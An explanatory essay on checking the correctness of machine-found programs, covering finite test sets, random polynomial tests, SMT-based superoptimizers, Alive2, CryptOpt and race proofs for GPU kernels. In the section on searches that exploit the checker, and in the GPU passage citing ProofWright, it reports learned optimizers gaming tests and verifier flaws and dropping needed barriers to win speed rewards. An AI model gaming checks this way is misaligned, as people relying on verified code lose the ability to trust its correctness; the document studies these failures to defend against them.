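A program that sorts three numbers only by comparing them with each other and moving them around will make the same moves on 10, 30, 20 as on 1, 3, 2, because every comparison comes out the same way. If it sorts one list, it must sort the other, so one test for each order pattern is enough. Three items have 13 patterns: six in which all the items differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. Five items have 541. A program of this kind that passes those 541 tests will correctly sort any five 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

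*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that builds short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. It is rewarded for both the speed of a routine and its correctness on a set of test lists. It found a routine for three items with 17 instructions instead of 18, and one for five items with 42 instead of 46. Both are now in LLVM's standard C++ library, along with a routine for four items.

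The instruction AlphaDev removed from the three-item routine shows why testing the whole program matters. One segment originally computed the smallest of A, B and C, but AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B. On its own, the new segment would turn 2, 3, 1 into 2, 3, 2 and lose the 1. It works because an earlier step puts B and C in order. A reviewer might easily miss that dependence, but the 13 tests cover it because they run the whole program.

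The proof holds only if the routine does nothing with the items except move them and compare them with one another, and no test can check this condition. For example, a routine might compare x and y by looking at the sign of x − y. It handles small numbers correctly, but if x is 2 billion and y is −2 billion, the difference doesn't fit in 32 bits and comes out negative. Tests would likewise miss a routine that compared an item with some built-in constant. So the reviewer must also read the instructions to confirm that the condition holds. AlphaDev builds its routines from a small set of instructions, mainly moves, comparisons and jumps, so a simple program could do this check.

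The number of patterns grows rapidly with the length of the list, and 16 items have about 5 quadrillion. A *sorting network* needs far fewer tests because it is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the items in two positions and puts the smaller one in the earlier position. The *zero-one principle* is the theorem that if a sorting network sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list. A network with 16 inputs therefore needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests.

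To prove this, suppose the network fails on some list, putting a larger item a ahead of a smaller item b. We then replace every item that is at least a with 1 and every other item with 0. An item that was no larger than another is still no larger, so each step still puts the two values in the right places. The output therefore has a 1 where a was, ahead of a 0 where b was, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones, which the tests would have caught.

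The principle fails for programs that can branch. A program could sort three items correctly except when they are already in strictly increasing order. It would pass all eight tests with zeros and ones, because three items can't be strictly increasing with only two values. Testing all 13 order patterns would reveal the error. The number of tests needed for a proof therefore depends on what the reviewer already knows about the program's structure.

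Fast methods for multiplying matrices allow another kind of finite check. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, each of which multiplies a sum of entries of A by a sum of entries of B. Two of the seven are

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)  and  m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Adding them gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, since the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, and this is the top-right entry of the product. To check that entry completely, a computer checks the coefficients of all 16 possible products of an entry of A with an entry of B. The coefficient must be 1 for the two products that belong in the entry and 0 for the other 14. The result has four entries, so there are 64 equations to check. If they all hold, the method is right for every pair of matrices, because its formula for each entry is the same polynomial as the one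 that defines the matrix product.

Novikov and colleagues report that a search procedure designed by AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. Verifying this means checking 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, each with a sum of 48 terms, which a laptop can do in a moment. Nobody has to understand or trust the search procedure, just as nobody had to trust the language model that helped find the 512-point cap set.

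The equations must hold exactly, and in the right number system. A search that adjusts coefficients by small steps may end at 0.49998, which must be replaced with ½ before the check is run. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, improved on Strassen for 4-by-4 matrices only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Because 2 counts as zero there, equations that hold in that system can fail for ordinary numbers. The check covers the method but not the code that implements it or the rounding errors on a real chip.

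### Random tests with a limit on the error

Writing out every coefficient becomes hopeless for a large computation, but random tests can do nearly as well if both programs compute polynomials. A polynomial in one variable of degree d, such as x³ − 2x with d = 3, is zero at no more than d points unless it is zero everywhere. The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* extends this to many variables. If P is a polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero, and a tester picks the value of each variable at random from a set S, then

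probability that P comes out as zero ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of values in the set. To compare two programs, let P be the difference between their outputs. For example, suppose a program replaces (x + y)² with x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2. If the tester picks x and y from about 2.1 billion values, one test misses the error with a probability of at most one in a billion.

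Random tests work much better here than on the absolute-value function because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong on even one input is wrong on almost all of them, while a general program can be wrong on only one.

Even if a search produced a million wrong candidates like this one, the probability that at least one would pass a single random test would be at most about one in a thousand. With two tests for each candidate, it would be less than one in a trillion. But the tester must draw new numbers after the program is final, because anyone who knows the numbers in advance can write a polynomial that is zero at exactly those points.

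The tester can avoid rounding errors by doing the arithmetic in a *finite field*, where every result is exact. One such field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by p. If p = 7, then 3 + 5 = 1. Division also works, so 1 ÷ 3 = 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1.

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a superoptimizer, a tool that searches for the fastest program equivalent to a given one. It works on programs that process the large arrays of numbers in neural networks. It splits a program into parts that use only matrix multiplication and similar steps, division, and a limited number of exponentials. For each part, it searches for faster versions and compares them with the original by random tests over finite fields. Wu and colleagues extended the theory behind these tests from polynomials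 to this wider class of programs, and users can make the probability of error as small as they like by running more tests. Wu and colleagues note that random tests give hardly any guarantee for general programs. Tools that optimize ordinary machine code, such as STOKE, need other methods of proof.

In one example, the original program divides each number in a list by a measure of the list's overall size, R, and then multiplies the list by a matrix W. Mirage found a version that does the division last:

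Σᵢ (xᵢgᵢ / R) Wᵢₖ = (Σᵢ xᵢgᵢWᵢₖ) / R

Here x is the input and g is a list of learned weights. The two sides are equal because R is the same for every term. This equality lets a single kernel do the whole computation without writing the intermediate list to the GPU's main memory. The kernel ran 1.9 times as fast as existing hand-written kernels on one type of GPU and 1.6 times as fast on another. Across the benchmarks, Wu and colleagues report speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times over existing systems.

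These tests establish that two versions are algebraically the same. But GPUs round their results, so versions that agree exactly over a finite field can differ slightly in use, and rounding needs a separate argument. The lemma also doesn't cover the parts of a neural network that aren't polynomials, such as ReLU, so it doesn't guarantee that tests will catch the kernel that returned its input unchanged.

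### Checking each answer instead of the program

Sometimes it is easier to check every answer as it comes out than to check the program once and for all. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. *Freivalds' test*, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, checks a claimed product C = AB with about 3n²:

1. Pick a list r of n random zeros and ones.
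2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A.
3. Compute Cr, and reject C if the two results differ.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most one half, and passes 20 independent rounds with probability below one in a million. For n = 4,096, the 20 rounds take about a billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product.

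Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns 51 as the last entry. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With r = (1, 1), they give (41, 93) and (41, 94), so the test rejects the answer. Whole numbers can be compared exactly, but with rounded numbers the tester must allow small differences and can miss a small error.

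A *certifying algorithm* goes further and returns extra information, called a certificate, that makes its answer easy to check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Dividing confirms that 18 goes into both, but there might be a larger common divisor. So the program also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic and leaves no probability of error.

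The drawback is that the check has to run every time the program does. If an answer fails, the system can fall back on a slow, trusted program, so users never receive a wrong answer but may wait longer. Checking makes little sense for very short routines, since confirming that three numbers are in order takes nearly as long as sorting them. Other answers have no known short certificate. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route visits 1,000 addresses and is 800 km long, but there is no known quick way, in general, to confirm that no shorter route exists.

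Where such a check is available, a discovered program has no advantage over learned weights, because the check applies to the answer regardless of what produced it. If a neural network proposes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it without anyone examining the weights. But most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a summary of a report or advice about a job offer, has no certificate that a simple program could check.

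## Proving that a faster program computes the same thing

The short routines for which checking every answer takes too much computation are often the ones most worth speeding up, because programs run them billions of times. Instead, one can prove once that the new routine matches the old one on every input. Mirage relies on random tests, but superoptimizers for ordinary machine code can't, so most use an SMT solver for this proof.

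### How the search and the solver work together

A typical superoptimizer repeats four steps:

1. It generates a candidate, either by listing short programs in order or by making a random change to an earlier candidate.
2. It runs the candidate on a few dozen inputs and discards it if any output differs from the original program's.
3. If the candidate passes, the tool translates both programs into one logical formula, which is true of an input when the two programs give different outputs for it.
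4. It passes the formula to a solver. If no input makes the formula true, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds such an input, the tool rejects the candidate and adds the input to its tests.

The quick tests save time. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, found that their tool, STOKE, could run almost 500,000 tests per second but well under 100 solver checks. They also found that after a few failed solver checks, the added inputs made the tests a good predictor of whether a candidate was correct. A weak set of tests wastes solver time but can't let a wrong program through, because every accepted program must also pass the solver check.

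### A worked example

Suppose a program must average two whole numbers between 0 and 255, rounding down. The obvious method is to add them and halve the sum. Each number fits in 8 bits, but the sum can reach 510, which does not. The reference program therefore does the addition in 16 bits. A search then finds a version that needs only 8:

(x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1)

AND produces a 1 in each binary position where both numbers have a 1. XOR produces a 1 where exactly one of them does. The symbol >> 1 means moving every bit one place to the right, which halves the number and drops any remainder. For 200 and 100, the steps are:

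| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| x | 11001000 | 200 |
| y | 01100100 | 100 |
| x AND y | 01000000 | 64 |
| x XOR y | 10101100 | 172 |
| (x XOR y) >> 1 | 01010110 | 86 |

The result is 64 + 86 = 150, which is correct. To check every other pair, the tool gives the solver this formula, in which X and Y are 16-bit copies of x and y:

(X + Y) >> 1 ≠ (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1)

A solver usually handles such a formula by turning each bit into a true-or-false variable and each operation into a small network of logic gates. It then searches for values that make the whole formula true, ruling out large groups of values at a time. No such values exist here, so the programs agree on all 65,536 pairs. They agree because x + y equals 2(x AND y) + (x XOR y). In the sum, a position where both numbers have a 1 counts twice, and a position where only one has a 1 counts once.

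A computer could also have tried all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Trying every pair is impossible for 64-bit numbers, but the formula for them is only about eight times as large.

If the old program had done its addition in 8 bits, the sum of 200 and 100 would have wrapped around from 300 to 44, and half of that is 22. The solver would then return a counterexample such as x = 200 and y = 100, where the old program outputs 22 and the new one outputs 150. The new program is better, but rejecting it is correct because it isn't equivalent to its reference. Random tests would also have caught this difference, since the programs disagree on 32,640 input pairs, almost half of the total.

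If the reviewer knows that no caller passes a number above 127, they can add that condition to the formula. No sum then exceeds 254, and the solver proves the two programs equivalent. The proof no longer applies if someone calls the function with a larger number.

### From listing programs to sampling them

Massalin coined the term "superoptimizer" in 1987 for a tool that exhaustively generated sequences from a chosen set of instructions, shortest first. It stopped at the first sequence that seemed to do the same job as the original program, based on a fast probabilistic test rather than a proof (Cabrera Arteaga, Donde and colleagues, 2020, *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode*).

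According to Schkufza and colleagues, Massalin's tool could reach sequences of 12 instructions, but only when restricted to between 10 and 15 types of instruction. Fifteen types allow 130 trillion sequences of that length, not counting the choice of registers. A modern x86 processor has nearly 400 types, which allow about 10³¹ sequences.

STOKE gives up on trying everything and samples programs at random. It guides the search with a cost that has two parts:

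cost = wrongness + slowness

Slowness is estimated from how long each instruction normally takes. Wrongness is the number of output bits that differ from the original's, added up over the tests (32 by default), plus penalties for crashes and similar faults. In the averaging example, the right answer, 150, is 10010110 in binary, and the wrong answer, 22, is 00010110. They differ in one bit, so the search can treat the 8-bit program as nearly right on this test, which a solver's yes or no would not allow.

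STOKE changes one instruction or swaps two, and always keeps the change if it improves the program's score. It sometimes keeps a change that worsens the score, so the search can pass through wrong programs on the way to a better one. Once a candidate passes every test, STOKE sends it to a separate solver-based validator.

STOKE found programs that compilers had missed. One was for a routine that multiplies large numbers in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The standard compiler GCC split the work into four multiplications and combined the results. STOKE used a single, wider multiplication instruction, and its 11-instruction program ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's. It was also slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. A series of small improvements to GCC's code would not have led to STOKE's program, because it used a different method.

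Counting wrong bits can also mislead the search. One of STOKE's test problems was to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer always has exactly one bit set, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong. STOKE failed to build a correct program for this problem from scratch, although it could improve an existing one.

The solver in STOKE's validator could not handle two or more 64-bit multiplications or divisions, and the test programs contained up to four. The validator therefore treats each of these operations as an unknown function that gives the same result for the same inputs. This is sound because anything proved for every possible function also holds for multiplication and division. But it makes the validator less complete: it can fail to prove that two equivalent programs match, because the solver can no longer use facts such as x × 8 being equal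 to x shifted left by three bits.

### Programs with undefined behaviour

*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, a tool that moved the search inside a compiler. Souper works with LLVM, an open-source compiler for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. LLVM translates a program into an intermediate language, improves it there and then produces machine code. Souper takes small fragments in the intermediate language and uses a solver to construct more efficient replacements. The search starts with a constant or an existing value, then tries a single instruction, then two.

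For example, a fragment from the Windows kernel took a number between 0 and 31, added 1 and checked whether the result was greater than 32. Souper replaced the fragment with "false". Souper can also use facts already established in the surrounding program, just as the reviewer used the limit of 127.

Souper's method for constructing replacements is complicated, but a much simpler checker can verify each replacement afterwards, so an error in construction need not lead to a wrong program. Sasnauskas and colleagues have more confidence in the checker than in the part that constructs the replacements.

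When Souper compiled LLVM itself, it found about 7,900 different improvements and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting compiler was 4.4 percent smaller but about 2 percent slower, and the team did not know why. In the Windows kernel, Souper found more efficient versions of 935 out of 15,846 code fragments. Microsoft's compiler already made many of these improvements, and the team added 40 new ones by hand, which made a build of Windows about 0.02 percent smaller.

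Some programs stopped working after Souper optimized them, even where its reasoning was valid. The cause was *undefined behaviour*, meaning operations for which a language requires no particular result. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and replace the test "x + 1 > x" with "true". On most processors, the original test would have been false for the largest integer, and a programmer may have written it to catch that case.

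Ordinary compilers use some of these freedoms, and Souper used more. Several programs in a standard set of benchmarks misbehaved unless the team switched this off. Some of LLVM's own tests still failed after that, probably because LLVM's code contains other kinds of undefined behaviour. Another failure occurred because the solver, Z3, returned a wrong answer. Its developers quickly fixed the error.

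Undefined behaviour means that "gives the same output on every input" is the wrong requirement for many real programs, since the original has no definite output on some inputs. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, use *refinement* instead. A new program refines the old one if, for every input, everything the new program might do is something the old one was allowed to do:

for every input i and output o, if the new program can produce o from i, then so can the old one.

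Under refinement, the new program may do anything where the old program's behaviour is undefined. If the old program may return either 0 or 1, a new program that always returns 0 is acceptable, but a program that always returns 0 can't be replaced by one that may return either. When the old program has exactly one allowed output for each input, refinement is the same as equivalence. A refinement check accepts any choice that the old program left open, including a harmful one, so it has the same weakness as the example of the email server that could choose the order of its messages.

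### Checking a real compiler

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and proving all of it correct is impractical. Alive2 instead compares the code before and after an optimization, using Z3 to check that the optimized code refines the original. This method, called *translation validation*, checks what the compiler did to one program rather than the compiler itself.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, which contains about 36,000 functions for testing optimizations. LLVM normally passes these tests, because they only compare the compiler's output with the text its developers expected. Alive2 reported 121 violations. Fifteen came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that fail whenever an outside tool is present. The team reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication.

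One bug concerned a sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d. To save instructions, LLVM computed a + c and b + d at the same time and then added the results. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127. If the four values are 100, −100, 100 and −100, adding them in order gives running totals of 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. In the new version, a + c is 200, which does not fit. The code carried a flag marking its additions as never overflowing, so the new version turned a well-defined result into an undefined one. The fix was to remove the flag.

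Other bugs came from disagreement about what the intermediate language meant. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings for one way of combining two of its features, and different parts of LLVM used several of them. The developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could decide which optimizations were wrong. Lopes's team wrote or helped with eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual.

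Alive2 did much less well on complete programs. The team compiled five applications, including the database SQLite, and gave the solver one minute and 1 GB of memory for each query. Added up over the five programs, the results for the roughly 24,400 pairs of functions that an optimization had changed were:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked successfully | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
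| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature that Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

Most of the violations came from one known error in LLVM. Supporting more features would lower the count in the last row, but allowing more time would not help much with the row above it, because raising the limit from one minute to five increased successful checks by less than 5 percent.

Even a successful check is weaker than a full proof if the function contains a loop, because Alive2 checks only a limited number of repetitions. The team tested it on 36 known LLVM bugs, chosen at random, and it found 29. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 65,000 repetitions of a loop, one involved a loop that never ended, and five depended on a function call changing a local variable, which Alive2 assumed could not happen.

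### Why loops and memory are hard

No tool can decide equivalence for all programs. For any program P, "run P, then return 0" is equivalent to "return 0" exactly when P finishes on every input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program finishes. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute.

The theorem doesn't apply to code without loops if its numbers and memory have a fixed size, because such code has a finite number of inputs and always stops. A solver can then determine in principle whether two such programs compute the same thing, though it may take too long.

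For code with loops, the simplest approach is to write out and check the first few repetitions. Suppose an old program computes n × c by adding c to a total n times, and a new one uses a multiplication instruction. If a tool writes out eight repetitions, it proves the programs equivalent for n up to 8, but not beyond. Some optimizations require writing out many more repetitions. When a compiler combines 32 repetitions into one, the tool Alive2 has to write out 64 of the original program's repetitions to cover two of the new program's.

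A proof for every n needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true however often the loop has run. Here it is "after i repetitions, the total is i × c". The proof has three parts:

- Before the loop starts, i is 0 and the total is 0, so the statement is true.
- If the total is i × c, one more repetition makes it i × c + c, which is (i + 1) × c.
- When the loop ends, i equals n, so the total is n × c.

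None of these parts contains a loop, so a solver can check each one. The hard part is finding the invariant. It is obvious here, but in a large program it may have to describe several data structures at once, and no method finds a suitable invariant in every case.

Sometimes the condition for leaving a loop is enough for an optimizer to replace the loop with its result. Cabrera Arteaga and colleagues applied Souper to 12 small programs, one of which counts upward until it finds a number whose square ends in 269,696. Souper replaced the loop with the answer, 25,264. This shrank the program from 45 instructions to 21, but the median reduction across the 12 programs was only 0.33 percent.

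Memory makes the proof harder because two addresses may be the same. Suppose a program stores 5 at address p and then reads address q. It reads 5 if p and q are equal, and otherwise it reads whatever was already at q. The solver has to allow for both cases, so STOKE's formula includes a condition of this kind for every pair of memory accesses, which means 45 pairs for ten accesses and 4,950 for a hundred. STOKE reduces the number by giving a fixed name to each place on the stack, where a function keeps its temporary values. Souper has no model of memory and treats anything read from it as an unknown input. This is safe, but it rules out any improvement that depends on what the program stored earlier.

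### Searches that exploit the checker

A solver reasons about a mathematical description of the processor, and that description can be wrong. Such errors matter more when a search is looking for programs that pass the solver's checks. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to rewrite machine code and rewarded it for programs that were faster and passed the checks. Their dataset contained about 25,000 functions from open-source projects.

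During training, the network found programs that exploited gaps in the tests or errors in the verifiers' description of x86 instructions. So the researchers required every program to pass the tests and two separate verifiers, and checked the reported successes by hand. The network beat GCC's most aggressive setting on 5.9 percent of the test functions.

So the ways of cheating that appeared with GPU kernels can also appear with a formal checker. The network didn't need to understand the flaw, since training rewards any program the checker accepts. Lopes and colleagues found six errors in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers, so the solver is also a possible target. One remedy is to prove the checker correct.

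### CryptOpt and a checker with its own proof

The strongest example of this approach comes from cryptography. To open a secure connection, a browser does arithmetic on very large numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers don't fit in one register, so the program splits each into several parts and handles the carries between them. Mistakes are easy to make and can compromise security.

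*Fiat Cryptography* is a compiler that generates this arithmetic with a proof in Rocq (then called Coq) that the result is correct. All major browsers use code from it. But the proof covered only the steps down to a simple intermediate language. An ordinary compiler, which might contain bugs, then had to turn this into machine code, which was slower than the best handwritten code.

Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt* (2023), replaced that last step with a random search and a checker that has been proved correct. The search starts with an arbitrary correct translation and repeatedly makes one of two changes. It either moves an operation to another point after its inputs are ready and before its result is needed, or replaces an instruction with another that does the same job. For example, x86 processors have several addition instructions that handle the carry differently.

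After each change, CryptOpt runs the old and new versions on the processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower. It tries 1,000 changes from each of 20 starting points, then another 180,000 on the best result. Because it measures real running time, it can adapt to a new processor without a description of how that processor works.

The checker then compares the final machine code with Fiat Cryptography's program. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, a method called *symbolic execution*. If a register holds a and the next instruction adds b to it, the checker records that the register now holds a + b. It stores these expressions in an *e-graph*, a structure in which expressions known to be equal share one entry.

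For example, Fiat Cryptography's program might compute (p + q) + r, while the machine code computes (q + r) + p. The checker removes the brackets and sorts the terms, so both become the sum of p, q and r and receive the same entry. Other rules handle cases such as adding two small numbers, which never produces a carry. If both programs' outputs have the same entries, the programs are equivalent.

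The checker is much simpler than an SMT solver, which must also split problems into cases and search through them. That simplicity made it feasible to prove the checker correct in Rocq. The theorem is that if the checker accepts a piece of machine code, running that code from any permitted starting state gives the same outputs as the original program and leaves all other memory unchanged. The theorem refers only to the original mathematical program and a description of x86 instructions, so nobody has to trust the random search, the e-graph or an ordinary compiler. The description of x86 still has to be right, as it did for the verifiers that Shypula's network exploited.

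However, the checker recognizes only what its rules cover. It would reject the 8-bit averaging program, for instance, unless somebody had proved a rule for the identity that program relies on. This rarely matters in CryptOpt, because the same team designed the search and the checker together. The search makes only changes that the checker's rules cover, so in normal operation every result should pass. The programs are also unusually easy to check because they contain no loops or branches, and every memory address is a fixed distance from a known starting point.

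These restrictions also help prevent timing leaks. The checker rejects any program with a jump, so a secret key can't affect which instructions an accepted program executes. Because the memory addresses are fixed, the key can't affect which memory the program accesses either. The theorem itself covers only outputs and the contents of memory, not timing.

Checking a program takes much less time than searching for one. The checker verifies the multiplication routine for Curve25519, a standard used in secure web connections, in 0.29 seconds. That routine has about 173 instructions. The largest routine has about 970 and takes a little over five minutes. Finding and verifying all 18 routines in the study took between 20 and 40 hours, depending on the machine. STOKE ran for more than three days without producing correct code for these functions from scratch. When it started from existing code,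 it mostly ran out of time or produced broken programs.

On average, CryptOpt's routines ran 1.74 times as fast as the same arithmetic compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as with Clang. Its multiplication routines for two large curves were 2 or 3 percent slower than GCC's.

Those averages are relative to C code from Fiat Cryptography. The gains nearly vanished when CryptOpt's code was compared with libraries that experts had tuned. In a complete operation on the curve that Bitcoin uses, it took 527,000 processor cycles, compared with 530,000 for the existing C version and 547,000 for the handwritten one. For Curve25519, it took 461,000, slightly more than the 455,000 of OpenSSL's best handwritten version. On the newest Intel processors in the study, though, it set records for both curves. The main benefit is that a proved program can be about as fast as an expert's, and a computer can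 produce another one for each new processor.

The proof also depends on having a suitable reference program. Kuepper and colleagues ran the search on the Bitcoin library's own C code, and the result was on average 4 percent faster than the library's handwritten routines. They couldn't use the checker to verify the result because Fiat Cryptography had no program that matched the C code.

A language model, rather than a random search, could propose the machine code. The model might well use an identity that the checker's rules don't include, and the checker would reject a correct program. A general SMT solver would accept more of these programs, but the reviewer would have to trust the solver. Solvers also slow down on the large numbers that cryptography uses, which is one reason Kuepper and colleagues wrote their own checker.

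### Circuits

Chip designers can also check whether any input makes two circuits produce different outputs. A circuit that does arithmetic in a single step has a fixed number of wires, with no loops or memory addresses. The formula for comparing two such circuits is therefore always finite, though multiplication can still make it very hard to solve.

AlphaEvolve worked on a circuit of this general kind, an arithmetic part of the matrix multiplication unit in Google's AI chips. It edited the circuit's source code to remove some unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues report that the change had to pass functional verification and that the chip's designers confirmed it was correct. Functional verification can mean simulating many inputs, proving equivalence or both, but only a proof covers every input. The change was also small, and tools used later in the design process found it independently.

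*CRYPTONITE* (2025) describes a tool that rewrites Fiat Cryptography's programs so that a hardware compiler can turn them into compact circuits. The tool uses e-graphs to find repeated patterns in the long lists of instructions, replaces them with loops and arrays, and verifies these rewrites.

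## Proving GPU kernels correct: parallel threads and rounding

The routines that CryptOpt proves correct run one instruction after another on whole numbers, so every input has exactly one right output. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once and usually computes with rounded numbers. Its result can depend on which thread reaches memory first and on the order in which it adds numbers. A proof therefore has to cover every order the threads might run in, and whoever asks for the proof has to decide how much difference in the last digits to accept.

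### Threads that share memory

A GPU program launches its threads in blocks. A block on an NVIDIA chip typically has 128 to 1,024 threads, in groups of 32 called *warps*. Each thread has its own registers, the threads in a block share a small, fast memory, and all blocks can use the GPU's large main memory. Unless the programmer synchronizes the threads, they may run in any order.

A *data race* occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Programmers prevent races with *barriers*, points where each thread waits until the others have arrived. Waiting takes time, so a search that rewards speed may favor kernels with fewer barriers. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) lists the removal of necessary synchronization among the common forms of reward hacking.

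Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, give an example of a missing barrier in a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices. Each block has 32 threads and computes one tile of the result in 16 rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. The threads copy the next piece of each matrix into shared memory.
2. They wait at a barrier until all the copying is done.
3. They read the pieces, multiply them and add the products to a running total.
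4. They wait at a second barrier before the next round overwrites the pieces.

The faulty version leaves out step 4. Suppose a thread should compute 3 × 5 in one round and 4 × 7 in the next, for a total of 43. If a faster thread replaces the 3 with the 4 before the first thread reads it, the first thread computes 4 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 48.

This kernel can pass every test, because on a particular GPU all 32 threads may happen to finish reading before any of them writes again. But NVIDIA doesn't promise that order, and another chip or a newer compiler could change it. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial has a similar problem. It presents seven increasingly fast kernels for adding up a list, and the last three rely on the threads of a warp staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA later stopped supporting. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ran their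 tool, Volta, on all seven. Volta reported races in those three and proved the other four equivalent.

### Sums that depend on their order

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. It can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them, so the order of addition matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, each addition of 1 rounds back down. Fast kernels usually split a long sum among many threads and then combine the partial sums, which changes the order of the additions. The new result may be more or less accurate than the old one, but it is rarely identical.

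Tests have to allow small differences, so they can miss a real mistake. Driscoll's team gives the example of a kernel that leaves out a step for clipping extreme values. It may look acceptable on some test inputs and still make the whole model less accurate.

### Four things one could prove

| Property | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No data races | Results that depend on the timing of threads | Whether the kernel computes the right thing |
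| Same output over exact real numbers | Wrong formulas, missing terms, wrong positions in an array | Rounding, overflow and special values |
| Same output bit by bit | Any difference from the reference | Whether the reference itself is accurate |
| Error below a stated bound | Results further from the reference than the bound | Whether the bound is small enough to be useful |

The last property is meant to allow only harmless rounding, but a bound has to hold for the worst possible input. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Each addition can be wrong by about one part in 17 million of the running total. If every number is close to 1, the total grows with each step and the errors can add up to about 0.5. With random positive and negative numbers, the total stays small and the actual error is usually thousands of times smaller, so a bound of 0.5 would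 allow many real mistakes. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds for reordered sums are huge for contrived inputs and give little useful insight. None of the systems below proves such a bound.

Requiring the same bits has the opposite drawback, because it rejects almost every kernel that adds in a new order.

### Proving that threads do not conflict

ProofWright, a system by Chatterjee and colleagues, has a language model annotate kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. A verifier called VerCors then checks the annotations. The annotations give each thread *permissions* for memory locations. To write to a location, a thread must hold the whole permission for it, which counts as 1. Any smaller share only lets the thread read. The shares for one location can't add up to more than 1, so no thread can write to it while another reads or writes.

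In a kernel that adds two lists, for example, thread i gets full permission for item i of the output and a small share of the permission for every input item. VerCors must show that no two threads write to the same location and that every write stays inside the array. If the model writes a wrong annotation, the proof fails.

Chatterjee's team tested ProofWright on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the 100 single-operation problems in KernelBench. It proved 74 of them free of races and illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel. In nine cases the model never found the right permissions. In the other 17, the annotations looked reasonable but the SMT solver behind VerCors was unstable. The solver failed on one correct kernel that added up several products, even though every access was within bounds, and succeeded when the researchers removed the last two terms.

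Some of the 74 guarantees hold only under certain conditions. For instance, the model may require exactly 256 threads in a block because that makes the proof easier. The researchers asked it for the weakest conditions that would work but did not confirm that it had found them.

One example in the paper is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1 wrote a kernel that passed repeated tests even though several blocks can write the same leftover elements at the end of a list. In the printed code, at most three elements are left over, and each block starts N elements after the previous one, where N is the number of threads per block. Two blocks can therefore write the same element only if N is one or two, which would be very unusual, and even then they would write the same value.

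LARK proves the absence of races in Lean. It divides a kernel into *phases*, the stretches between barriers. Let W(u) be the set of locations that thread u writes during a phase, and R(u) the set it reads. For every two threads u and v in the same phase, LARK requires that

W(u) ∩ W(v) = ∅ and W(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

The second barrier in the matrix kernel puts reading the old piece and writing the new one in different phases, so the proof succeeds. Without the barrier, both happen in the same phase, so some location is in both W(u) and R(v) and the proof fails. The two threads and the location can be read from the failed proof.

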